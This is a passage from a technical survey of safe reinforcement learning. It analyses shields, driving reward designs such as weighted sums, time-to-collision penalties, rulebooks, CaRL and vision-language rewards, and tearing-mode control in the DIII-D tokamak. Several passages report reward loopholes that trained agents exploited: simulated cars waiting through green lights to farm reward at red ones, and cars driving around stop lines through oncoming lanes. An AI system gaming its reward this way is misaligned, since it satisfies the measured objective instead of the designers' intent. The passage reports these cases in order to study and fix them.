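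Several newer methods learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers it while the agent runs, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its shield from a learned model. Neither approach can account for a danger that is absent from both the data and the designer's assumptions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from recorded data and assumes the worst probabilities consistent with that data. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 cases of going in Hazard without a crash. At 95 percent confidence, p could still be as high as 0.003, so a shield with a threshold of 0.001 would block going. The shield would need about 3,000 crash-free cases to allow it. This is a sensible use of data from human drivers, but it requires someone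 to have already taken the risk of going in Hazard.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues is the best answer to the complaint that shields are too cautious, and their experiments support it. A simulated robot car had two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and let the action through only if the robot could still reach safety. With this filter, the robot committed no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter. With a filter based on a learned safety estimate, it committed some violations, but fewer than with the unfiltered methods.

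However, this robot is always safe once it stops, unlike an aircraft or a car on a motorway. The theorem also compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail, so it does not account for the 0.68 points lost by using the shield on the road at p = 0.01. In traffic, it may be impossible to prevent every collision, because another driver can hit a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers therefore often weaken the rule so that it does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by others. Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress, which keeps it moving but accepts more risk where the safe options have run out.

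A shield also depends on its sensor measurements. Krasowski and colleagues describe guarantees that require measurements with a known maximum error and a model that covers everything the real system might do. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) extends shields to agents that see only part of the state, but warns that they may break the safety rule if the model's structure differs from reality.

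If the road shield misses half of all hazards, an agent that has learned to propose "go" everywhere will go in half of them. At p = 0.01, a penalty above 0.83 per intervention trains the agent to slow down on its own. Like the earlier penalty that relied on an imperfect detector, this one works only if the agent can recognize Hazard without the shield.

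## Driving: how published rewards price safety and where they fail

A typical reward for a simulated car adds up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules:

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules

The weights in a driving reward set how much of one objective the car should give up for another. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car earns reward at every step for distance covered and for speed, and loses some for straying from the lane centre. At the end it receives a bonus for finishing the route or a fixed penalty for crashing or leaving the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses only three terms: 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for going off the road.

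*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Going by the references it lists, 72 papers have a reward term for collisions, 59 have one for speed and 38 have one for distance from the lane centre. Only 7 have a general term for breaking traffic rules, such as running a red light.

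### From a flat penalty to time to collision

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount for every collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers vary the penalty by who is hit. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward function subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also subtracts 15 for driving off the road and adds 25 for arriving.

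Other penalties grow with the car's speed v, in metres per second. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, subtracts 1000 × (v² + 0.5). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where C is a weight between 0 and 1. The choice of formula matters most in a doomed state. For the car travelling at 30 mph with a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, braking cuts the squared penalty by about 85 percent and the linear one by 36 percent, but leaves a flat penalty unchanged.

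Both formulas use the car's own speed, so rear-ending a car that is moving almost as fast gets the same penalty as hitting a wall. *How to Brake?* (2025) instead uses the difference in speed between the vehicles.

A penalty based on time to collision applies before any impact. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the car loses 0.1 reward at each step when the time to collision is below a threshold. With a threshold of 3 seconds, a car closing on a parked lorry at 10 metres per second starts to lose reward 30 metres away, and one closing at 20 metres per second starts to lose it 60 metres away.

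A penalty for a short time to collision still misses some danger. Two cars travelling five metres apart at the same speed on a motorway have an infinite time to collision, because neither is gaining on the other. The following car receives no penalty until the one in front brakes. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous risk term, which could also use headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. *How to Brake?* combines an impact penalty with a risk term based on time to collision and distance. Such risk terms are still unusual in CARLA research. Delavari and colleagues name only two papers that penalize a short time to collision, although a few others penalize near misses or small gaps.

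### The same reward in every context

More broadly, Abouelazm and colleagues criticize all the rewards they reviewed for not adapting to the driving context, such as the region, the weather or the type of road. For example, the target speed is often the speed limit, even in rain or heavy traffic. Some papers switch between rewards according to features of the current state, but Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that hand-written conditions can cover real traffic. They suggest reward machines, which divide a task into stages, each with its own reward, and specify when to move between them.

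The criticism is less serious for weather than it sounds, because a large enough collision penalty can teach a car to slow down on simulated wet roads. But that penalty may not teach the car to follow traffic rules, because breaking one may have no consequence.

Sisask and colleagues trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for giving way at stop lines, which the researchers treated as yield signs. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of tests. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the result in only one test. A reward for yielding would have to depend on who has priority, and the researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

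Even a conditional penalty can fail if its condition is too narrow. The same cars lost reward for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. They suggest also penalizing cars for driving through the junction while the light is red.

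Their paper also uses "reward conditioning", which means something different from a state-conditioned reward. Each simulated car has its own randomly chosen reward weights, which the policy receives as inputs and which stay the same throughout a drive. Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often, but the rate stopped falling once the weight exceeded about 0.25. This fits the theory that a penalty only needs to pass a threshold. Collisions also depend on the other driver. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 percent of all pairs include such a car.

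### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They reconstructed the reward in detail for 10 of the papers, mostly by writing to their authors, and then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Shaping mixed into the objective | 13 of 19 papers |
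| Ranking of outcomes that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Too much accepted risk | all 9 rewards |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | none catastrophic, but a racing agent hugged the track centre |
| Missing outcomes | for example, passenger comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | for example, car damage in both collision and repair costs |
| Tuning by trial and error | all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
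| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms include rewards for overtaking and penalties for any steering away from straight ahead. One paper penalizes having the turn signal on. Of the 13 papers with shaping, Knox and colleagues studied eight in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same.

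Designers who used trial and error changed the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used to tune it. Tuning this way also makes later comparisons between algorithms unfair.

The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The reward from the original CARLA paper gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for complete collision damage, which is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of travel. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes halfway scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

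Finishing the route scores 1,003, so an agent that can avoid the crash still scores higher by doing so. The bad ranking matters when the agent cannot drive the route safely, because setting off then scores higher than staying put.

### From reward weights to an accepted crash rate

Two rewards passed the ranking check, and Knox and colleagues used a finer test to find how much risk they allow. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

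G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

A 2018 reward by Isele and others, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for success, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. The equation then gives p = 0.835. A car that crashes on one attempt in six therefore scores as well as one that never sets off. To convert this into distance, they use

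distance per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

The first term counts successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the result is one collision every 110 metres. The crash penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10 for the indifference point to be one crash in 10,000 attempts.

LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward, at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a driver who only just met this standard would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's, though one was for a racing game and should not be judged by the standards of real roads. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −516 for LeTS-Drive, but the formula and their value of p both give about −2,342.)

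The 1.02 km figure is for a collision at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. If the crash happened at 30 mph and nothing else changed, the squared speed term would raise the indifference point to about 81 km per collision. The penalty is stricter for more harmful crashes, but 81 km is still far short of an acceptable standard.

The number of crashes a reward permits depends on the penalty for waiting as well as the penalty for crashing. Isele and others allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocks the driver's view, so the penalty for waiting there is 3 instead of 1. If crossing takes the same time as before, the indifference point falls from 110 to about 47 metres per collision. The reward therefore permits more crashes at the junctions where the car can see less.

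Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic crash penalty would teach an unskilled agent not to move at all. They answer that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The test only compares driving with staying parked, so a reward can fail it and still produce a careful driver, if careful driving is possible and earns more reward than reckless driving.

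### The blocked lane

Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case in which a stationary obstacle blocks the lane. The car could wait, but the penalty for making no progress eventually exceeds the penalty for hitting the obstacle, so the reward can favour a crash.

A reward that Jianyu Chen and others published in 2019, for driving through a roundabout, can penalize waiting more than crashing. A stationary car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, or 1 point per second, while a collision subtracts 10 points and ends the run. Waiting 10 seconds therefore loses as many points as crashing, and waiting the full 50 seconds allowed loses 50. Discounting by the paper's factor of 0.99 every 0.4 seconds only moves the break-even point from 10 seconds to about 11.5.

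This comparison assumes that the lane stays blocked. Driving at 5 metres per second earns 49 points per second after the time penalty, so if the lane clears with at least one second left, the car scores higher by waiting than by crashing. Moving more than 2 metres from the route also ends the run, but the penalty is only 1, about a tenth of the penalty for a collision. A car with room to swerve can therefore avoid the penalty for waiting without crashing.

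*From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) uses different penalties but has a similar problem. It deducts 1 + v for a collision, where v is speed in metres per second, and 10 for running out of time, so the car loses less by crashing at any speed below 9 metres per second (about 20 mph) than by waiting too long. It deducts at least 20 for leaving the lane by more than 3.5 metres, so the car would lose less by hitting something at 40 mph than by swerving that far to avoid it.

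In Chen's reward, a collision penalty above 50 would make waiting the better choice. Alternatively, the designer could remove the time penalty while the lane is blocked, which would make the reward state-conditioned.

Such conditions can create their own loopholes. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the reward of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent. The car earns reward for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Because CARLA's lights are red most of the time, some cars learned to wait through the short green phase and collect more reward at the next red. This behaviour eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the final policies still approached green lights unusually slowly. The bonus for slowing in Hazard on the two-state road had the same flaw.

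### The case for weighted sums

Weighted sums are easy to write and can give the agent feedback at every step instead of only at the end of a drive. This steady feedback seems to have helped when Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's sum with a simpler reward based on route progress. They used driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions. With 256 samples per training update, training with Roach's reward gave a score of 34, compared with 21 for the simpler reward.

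With 1,024 samples per update, Roach's reward scored 2 and the simpler one scored 38. On many routes the car learned to stay still, which earned good rewards for position and direction but a poor one for speed. The advantage of the sum therefore depended on how the agent was trained.

The best evidence that a weighted sum of reward terms can produce very careful simulated driving comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion km. The reward combines terms for goals, collisions, lane position, traffic signals and smooth driving, with random weights for each car. The trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation and beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks.

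The formula alone does not explain that success. Sisask and colleagues used a similar reward, but their networks were a tenth the size and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500. On one CARLA benchmark, their two policies scored 29 and 30, while that of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues scored 93.

Designers still have to choose the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money so that they share a unit. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate and one death per crash, the risk costs about 12 cents per mile. Other terms, such as comfort or the harm done by breaking a law, are harder to convert. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest replacing weights with rulebooks, which rank the rules by priority.

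## Driving: rule exceptions, multiplied penalties and rewards judged by models

Censi and others introduced rulebooks in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule scores how well a planned path complies with it. In the strictest form, a planner compares two paths on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie, so no gain in comfort can make up for a collision.

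Suppose a parked lorry blocks a car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows an exception when the lane is blocked. If staying in lane ranks above making progress, the car waits until the lorry moves. If progress ranks higher, the car crosses the line whenever that saves time, even when its lane is clear. Neither ranking is right in both situations, so the ranking has to change with the situation.

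### A smaller lane penalty when the lane is blocked

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built a reward for this case. Its rule-following part is

ρ₁ × c₁ × collision + ρ₁ρ₂ × c₂ × l × out of lane + ρ₁ρ₂ × l × off road

Each of the three rule terms is −1 if any point on the planned path breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise. Here l is the distance travelled in the last step, and c₁ and c₂ are scaling factors. Both ρ₁ and ρ₂ are normally 1, but ρ₂ drops to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle. With c₂ = 1, this reduces the penalty for driving 20 metres in the oncoming lane from 20 points to 2.

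These priorities are still weights. If both scaling factors are 1, a collision carries the same penalty as driving 10 metres out of lane during an exception, whereas in a strict rulebook no distance out of lane would be as bad as a collision. The designer has to make c₁ large enough to keep collision avoidance the top priority.

Passing may be the best policy even without the exception. The car also earns 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the right lane, or 10 if it gets there in the wrong position across the road. A car that stops behind the lorry earns nothing. With c₂ = 1 and no discounting, passing is worth 40 points even at the full lane penalty, so the exception changes the best policy only if c₂ is above 3. Below that, the smaller penalty could help only by making passing easier to learn.

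Bogdoll and colleagues created 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the lane, and used 800 of them for training. They trained the car on ordinary driving for 3,000 steps before adding obstacles. They first tried two standard algorithms that set acceleration and steering directly. Both failed, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference.

The large improvement came from changing the actions so that the car chose how far to move sideways and a planner turned that choice into a smooth path. One of the algorithms did much better with this change, and the rulebook improved its results further. Bogdoll and colleagues show the scores only as curves. In most of the remaining failures, the car returned to its own lane too early.

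The reward function relies on the simulator to report when an obstacle is near. Bogdoll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it matters little for training in simulation because the car no longer needs the reward once trained. The car itself has to recognize the blocked lane from an image. Defining the exception is harder, because distance alone doesn't distinguish a lorry that is blocking the lane to unload from one that is only waiting at a red light.

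### A penalty for risky positions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) also starts from rulebooks, but uses their hierarchy to set fixed weights of 1 for traffic rules, progress and risk, 0.25 for driving style and 0.0625 for comfort. It ranks progress near the top, though rulebooks often rank it last, because a car with little to gain from progress may learn to stay parked. It also drops the penalty for running out of time, so a car behind a stationary obstacle no longer has a reason to ram it.

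Their main addition is a risk penalty that surrounds other vehicles like a field:

[(x/r_x)^a + (y/r_y)^b + 1]^(−4)

Here x and y are the lengthwise and sideways gaps to the other vehicle, and r_x and r_y are the gaps the car should keep. The exponents a and b depend on how the two vehicles meet. One version of the penalty uses fixed values for r_x and r_y, and the other calculates them from a worst case in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently.

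For two cars both travelling at 6 metres per second, the worst-case gap is 7.4 metres. If the actual gap is 5 metres and the cars are directly in line, the penalty is about 0.47 before weighting. The field therefore penalises close following at equal speed, which a time-to-collision penalty misses.

The test took place at simulated junctions without traffic lights, at three levels of traffic. Each cell gives the result without the risk penalty and then with it:

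| Traffic density | Success | Collision | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.0% → 73.1% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% → 60.6% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 36.3% → 48.4% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21 percent on average, but the table shows a fall of 21 percentage points, or about 42 percent in relative terms. However, more cars left the road, which offset nearly half of the gain. Collisions and off-road exits together fell by 9 to 15 points.

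Abouelazm and colleagues describe the extra off-road exits as a necessary trade-off, but the reward does not explain them. It subtracts 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed, so the agent never loses fewer points by leaving the road than by colliding.

The experiment also has no version with a plain time-to-collision penalty. For vehicles on crossing paths, which are common at junctions, the worst-case part of the risk penalty is based on time to collision, so a much simpler penalty might have achieved a good part of the improvement.

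### Progress multiplied by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues multiply where the other designs add. The reward for their driving policy, CaRL, is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule and smaller when it breaks it:

| Situation | Factor |
|---|---|
| In an oncoming lane or on the pavement | 0 |
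| Away from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Collision predicted within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Harsh braking, steering or acceleration | between 1 and 0.5 |

Major infractions end the episode. They include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

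On a 1 km route, a metre of progress earns 0.1 points. The same metre earns 0.05 if the car is 4 km/h over the limit, and 0.025 if it is also about to hit something. Because these penalties are multiplied rather than added, a factor of zero cancels everything earned in that step, and the car can't make up for it with good scores on other terms.

This reward can also handle the parked lorry without a special exception. If the car passes it by driving 20 metres in the oncoming lane, it gives up 2 points, while waiting earns nothing and eventually ends the episode. But the car also has an incentive to cross a solid line and overtake a slow tractor if the time saved is worth more than the points it gives up. To distinguish the legal manoeuvre from the illegal one, the reward needs a condition that refers to the blocked lane.

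A car can complete a route only once, so the total is limited to 100 points and waiting earns no extra points. This removes the incentive in Roach's reward that led some cars to wait at green lights for the next red. Jaeger and colleagues show one such car standing still after about 2 million training samples. A fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it.

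CaRL's simpler reward overtook Roach's when the training batches grew from 256 to 1,024 samples. The gap at 1,024 samples is many times the variation between the five training runs. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth the training signal, which makes it easier to get stuck in a poor solution such as standing still.

Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience at once. With 16,384 samples per update and 300 million samples in total, CaRL scored 64, compared with 31 for a version trained on 10 million. Training took a week on a server with eight GPUs. The best policy trained by imitation scored 62, and the original Roach scored 22. Jaeger and colleagues did not train with Roach's reward on 300 million samples, so the 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach reflects the extra training as well as the reward.

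PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored higher, at 73. It completed every route, whereas CaRL completed 82 percent of the distance on average. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, at 12.5 km/h against 16.4, and had advance information about which type of dangerous scenario was coming.

### The price of a crash in CaRL

CaRL's reward penalizes crashes lightly. A car that crashes halfway through its route scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the ranking check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier designs. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty, T, small so that it would not deter an unskilled car from setting off.

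Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 every tenth of a second, which further reduces the points lost in a crash. At CaRL's average speed on a 1 km route, the future reward is worth about 4.6 points at any moment before the last stretch. A crash forfeits those points and adds a penalty of 1, for a total loss of about 5.6. Waiting five seconds loses about 1.8 points. If the car can either go now at some risk or wait five seconds and go safely, going now has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a crash is below about 32 percent.

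A larger T would correct this, and the designer could raise it as the driving improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest.

Near the end of a route, the car has even less reward left to lose. This was a problem in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, because each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. Jaeger and colleagues found that the cars drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions, so they added a constant bonus for every step the car survived, worth up to 60 of the 100 points.

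Results on nuPlan also suggest that multiplying is not always best. CaRL scored 91.3 there when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car, slightly below a rule-based planner's 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version on twice as many samples, with a reward that summed the terms for speed, comfort and time to collision using the benchmark's weights. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, better than the planner.

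In preliminary tests, the same sum of rewards did worse in CARLA, where a stationary car can earn the rewards for speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and recorded vehicles may hit it if it stops. So a sum can work well when standing still is a poor option in the simulator.

### Danger judged by a vision-language model

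A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is in more danger than one standing on it, even though the distance to the car is almost the same. That difference is hard to write as a formula, so some designers use a vision-language model, a neural network that relates images to text.

The usual choice is CLIP, which converts images and sentences into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and a sentence that match. A reward can then compare the current scene with one sentence describing a clear road and another describing a crash:

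½ × similarity(scene, clear road) − ½ × similarity(scene, crash)

Fixed sentences like these cannot describe a new hazard. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, smaller model to write new sentences. When the scene differs enough from recent scenes, this model describes the present danger and the ideal outcome, and CLIP compares the scene with both descriptions.

The full DriveMind reward adds this comparison to three other parts: a reward for the task, a prediction of how close the next scene will be to the ideal, and a product of scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. Wasif and colleagues call the product a strict safety veto, but if one of its scores is zero, only the product becomes zero, and the car can still earn reward from the other three parts.

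In the CARLA town used for training, DriveMind reached its destination without a collision in 97 percent of episodes. VLM-RL, an earlier method with fixed sentences, did so in 93 percent, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. DriveMind's success rate fell to 67 percent when the comparison to the written descriptions was removed, and removing the product of driving scores reduced it to zero because the car hardly moved. The model's judgement was useful only when added to a conventional reward for driving.

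Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, use the model's judgement to set a target speed. The calculation has four steps:

1. CLIP compares a view of the scene from above with the two fixed sentences.
2. An object detector searches the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals.
3. If it finds any, a larger model looks at the last few frames and describes the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. CLIP compares the camera image with that description and with the clear-road sentence.
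4. The program adds the two results and converts the sum to a safety score R between 0 and 1. The target speed is R times the top speed.

The reward is again a product of scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. The speed score is

1 − |v − R × v_max| / v_max

With a pedestrian ahead and R = 0.25, a car at top speed gets a speed score of 0.25, and one at a quarter of top speed gets 1. If R is 0, a stationary car gets 1, so it earns as much as a car driving at top speed on a clear road. This weakness led Roach's cars to wait at green lights. Ending the episode after 90 seconds of standing still limits how much reward a car can collect this way.

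Huang and colleagues tested each method on ten routes after three separate training runs. Traffic included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as cars:

| Reward | Success | Collisions per episode | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted sum | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
| VLM-RL, fixed sentences | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate, but it collided twice as often as VLM-RL. Its collisions were much slower, which would make them much less harmful to a pedestrian. But each method had only 30 test drives, so the collision speeds are based on about six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL, and the success rates of 57 and 50 percent differ by only two drives.

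Huang and colleagues also trained cars without any collision penalty, to see whether the model's judgement was enough by itself. It reduced collisions but was a poor substitute for a penalty. In these runs, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no penalty and did not end the episode. Cars trained with DriveVLM-RL had 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for a hand-written reward for smooth driving. By the end, 27 percent of DriveVLM-RL's episodes still included at least one.

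In four towns not used in training, DriveVLM-RL's success rate averaged 6 percent, compared with 14 percent for the smooth-driving reward. Its collisions were still slower, at 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h.

When the larger model made more frequent judgements, describing every frame, the success rate fell to 30 percent in a single training run. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to false alarms, such as a warning on a clear road that a vehicle might suddenly appear. The extra processing also made the rewards lag behind the policy.

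### Cost and tests on real vehicles

DriveVLM-RL uses its language model only during training, so the model doesn't delay the finished policy's reactions. Training ran on three 48 GB GPUs and produced about one description per second. In four sample drives, the detector triggered the larger model on 11 to 66 percent of frames.

That rate is a serious obstacle to training on CaRL's scale. Describing 11 percent of 300 million samples at one per second would take just over a year. More GPUs would shorten this. A designer could also describe only a small share of the dangerous frames, but the policy would then learn from fewer of the judgements that justify the method.

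None of these projects used its trained policy to drive a real car. Wasif and colleagues applied DriveMind's similarity reward to 10,000 dash-cam images, where it averaged 0.118, compared with 0.130 in simulation. These averages are similar, but they don't show that the reward recognizes danger, because Wasif and colleagues didn't check whether the images with low rewards were the dangerous ones.

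Huang and colleagues analysed a recording from a full-size vehicle driving around an obstacle. The reward turned negative when the obstacle came close and recovered once the vehicle had passed. This is a better check because the reward changed at the right moment, but it covers only one manoeuvre.

### Detailed conditions or more training

Jaeger and colleagues argue that detailed rewards can limit how well a car learns to drive. Roach's reward compares the car's speed and position with targets from hand-written rules, so a car that finds a better manoeuvre than the rules prescribe loses reward for it. CaRL's penalty factors also make its reward depend on the situation, but they don't prescribe which manoeuvre the car should choose.

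The argument is convincing for targets, but it does not rule out sums of rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a self-play policy on a sum of rewards with random weights. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it scored 93.8 on the nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic, compared with 93.1 for the best version of CaRL. It needed about a trillion samples instead of a billion, although its faster simulator kept the total compute similar. Roach's reward may therefore fail with large batches more because of its particular terms than because it adds them up.

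For ordinary traffic, a simple reward with a lot of training seems better, provided the crash penalty is high enough. Detailed reward conditions are easier to justify for legal rules, such as those on crossing solid lines, because breaking them in simulation has no consequence that the car could learn from.

The most useful missing experiment would be to train some cars with CaRL's reward and others with the rule exception of Bogdoll and colleagues, on the same 1,000 blocked lanes and with the same algorithm and number of samples. Adding slow vehicles that the cars may not legally overtake would test whether cars learn anything from the exception that they would not learn from CaRL's reward. The language-model rewards need a similar comparison. VLM-RL succeeded in 93 percent of episodes in the DriveMind tests and 40 percent in the DriveVLM-RL tests, so the scores of DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL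 cannot be compared across papers. Huang and colleagues tested neither DriveMind nor CaRL.

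## Fusion plasmas, robots and language models

People can usually recognize the dangers that a reward should penalize on a road, but often cannot in a fusion reactor, so the reward there has to rely on a prediction. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a superheated gas, called a plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion but also tends to worsen tearing modes, which are instabilities in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, letting heat escape. A severe tearing mode ends in a disruption, the loss of the whole plasma. *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes* (Benjamin, Rea and colleagues, 2025) lists tearing modes as the leading cause of disruptions at JET, a large tokamak in Britain.

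### Fusion: pressure below a threshold, stability above it

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Jaemin Seo and others trained a controller to avoid tearing modes on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The reward depends on "tearability", a neural network's prediction of the likelihood of a tearing mode. The reward increases with plasma pressure while tearability is below a threshold, but above it the agent is instead penalized for higher tearability. Extra heating that raises both pressure and tearability is therefore rewarded in a stable plasma and penalized in one close to tearing.

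The network learned from past experiments on DIII-D, and the researchers chose the threshold. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, describes several versions of the controller with different levels of caution. The one used in the experiment had a threshold of 0.5, fixed during training. According to Princeton Engineering's *Using AI to wrangle fusion energy* (2024), the network could forecast a tearing mode up to 300 milliseconds ahead, long enough for the controller to prevent it.

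On the real machine, the controller adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of the particle beams that heat it. Tearability stayed below 0.5 and no tearing mode appeared. The pressure (measured relative to the magnetic field) was higher than in a stable reference run, and the controller used the beam power more efficiently. Rothstein and colleagues compare one controlled run with one stable and one unstable reference run. This is good evidence that the method can work on a reactor, but it gives little indication of how often it would fail. Princeton Engineering calls the result a proof of concept and lists more tests on DIII-D as the first next step.

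A threshold gives the agent a reason to stay just below it, as in the earlier methods that weight rewards by risk. But the plasma's shape also affects its stability, so the controller could look for combinations with high pressure and low tearability. The Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) calls the path the controller found a "valley of tearability".

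A later controller on DIII-D puts the threshold in the machine's control program instead of the reward. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes how the controller allocates the gyrotrons, microwave sources that can drive current in the plasma. When the predicted probability of a tearing mode passes 10 percent, one gyrotron switches from its usual job to stabilizing the place where the tear would form. At 20 percent, another gyrotron joins it. The program smooths the prediction so that one bad measurement does not redirect the microwaves. Rothstein and colleagues report that this controller also avoided tearing modes and kept the pressure higher.

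The researchers can change the 10 percent threshold to 15 percent without retraining anything, which is an advantage over putting a threshold in the reward. False alarms also do less damage in the control program, where they move a gyrotron for a while, than in the reward, where they teach the agent to give up pressure in similar plasmas. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025), Benjamin and colleagues report that a predictor of this kind caught 90 percent of tearing modes with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. If that rate applies to stable runs and one run in ten would otherwise tear, the predictor raises about two false alarms for every correct one.

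DIII-D's control software also limits every command to a permitted range before sending it, which works like a simple shield. If an essential sensor fails, the controller sends no command, although *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* notes that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. Sensors may be a bigger problem in a power plant, where radiation and cost limit which ones engineers can install. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a power plant may also lack some of the heating systems these controllers use.

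### Fusion: rewards for shutting down and starting up

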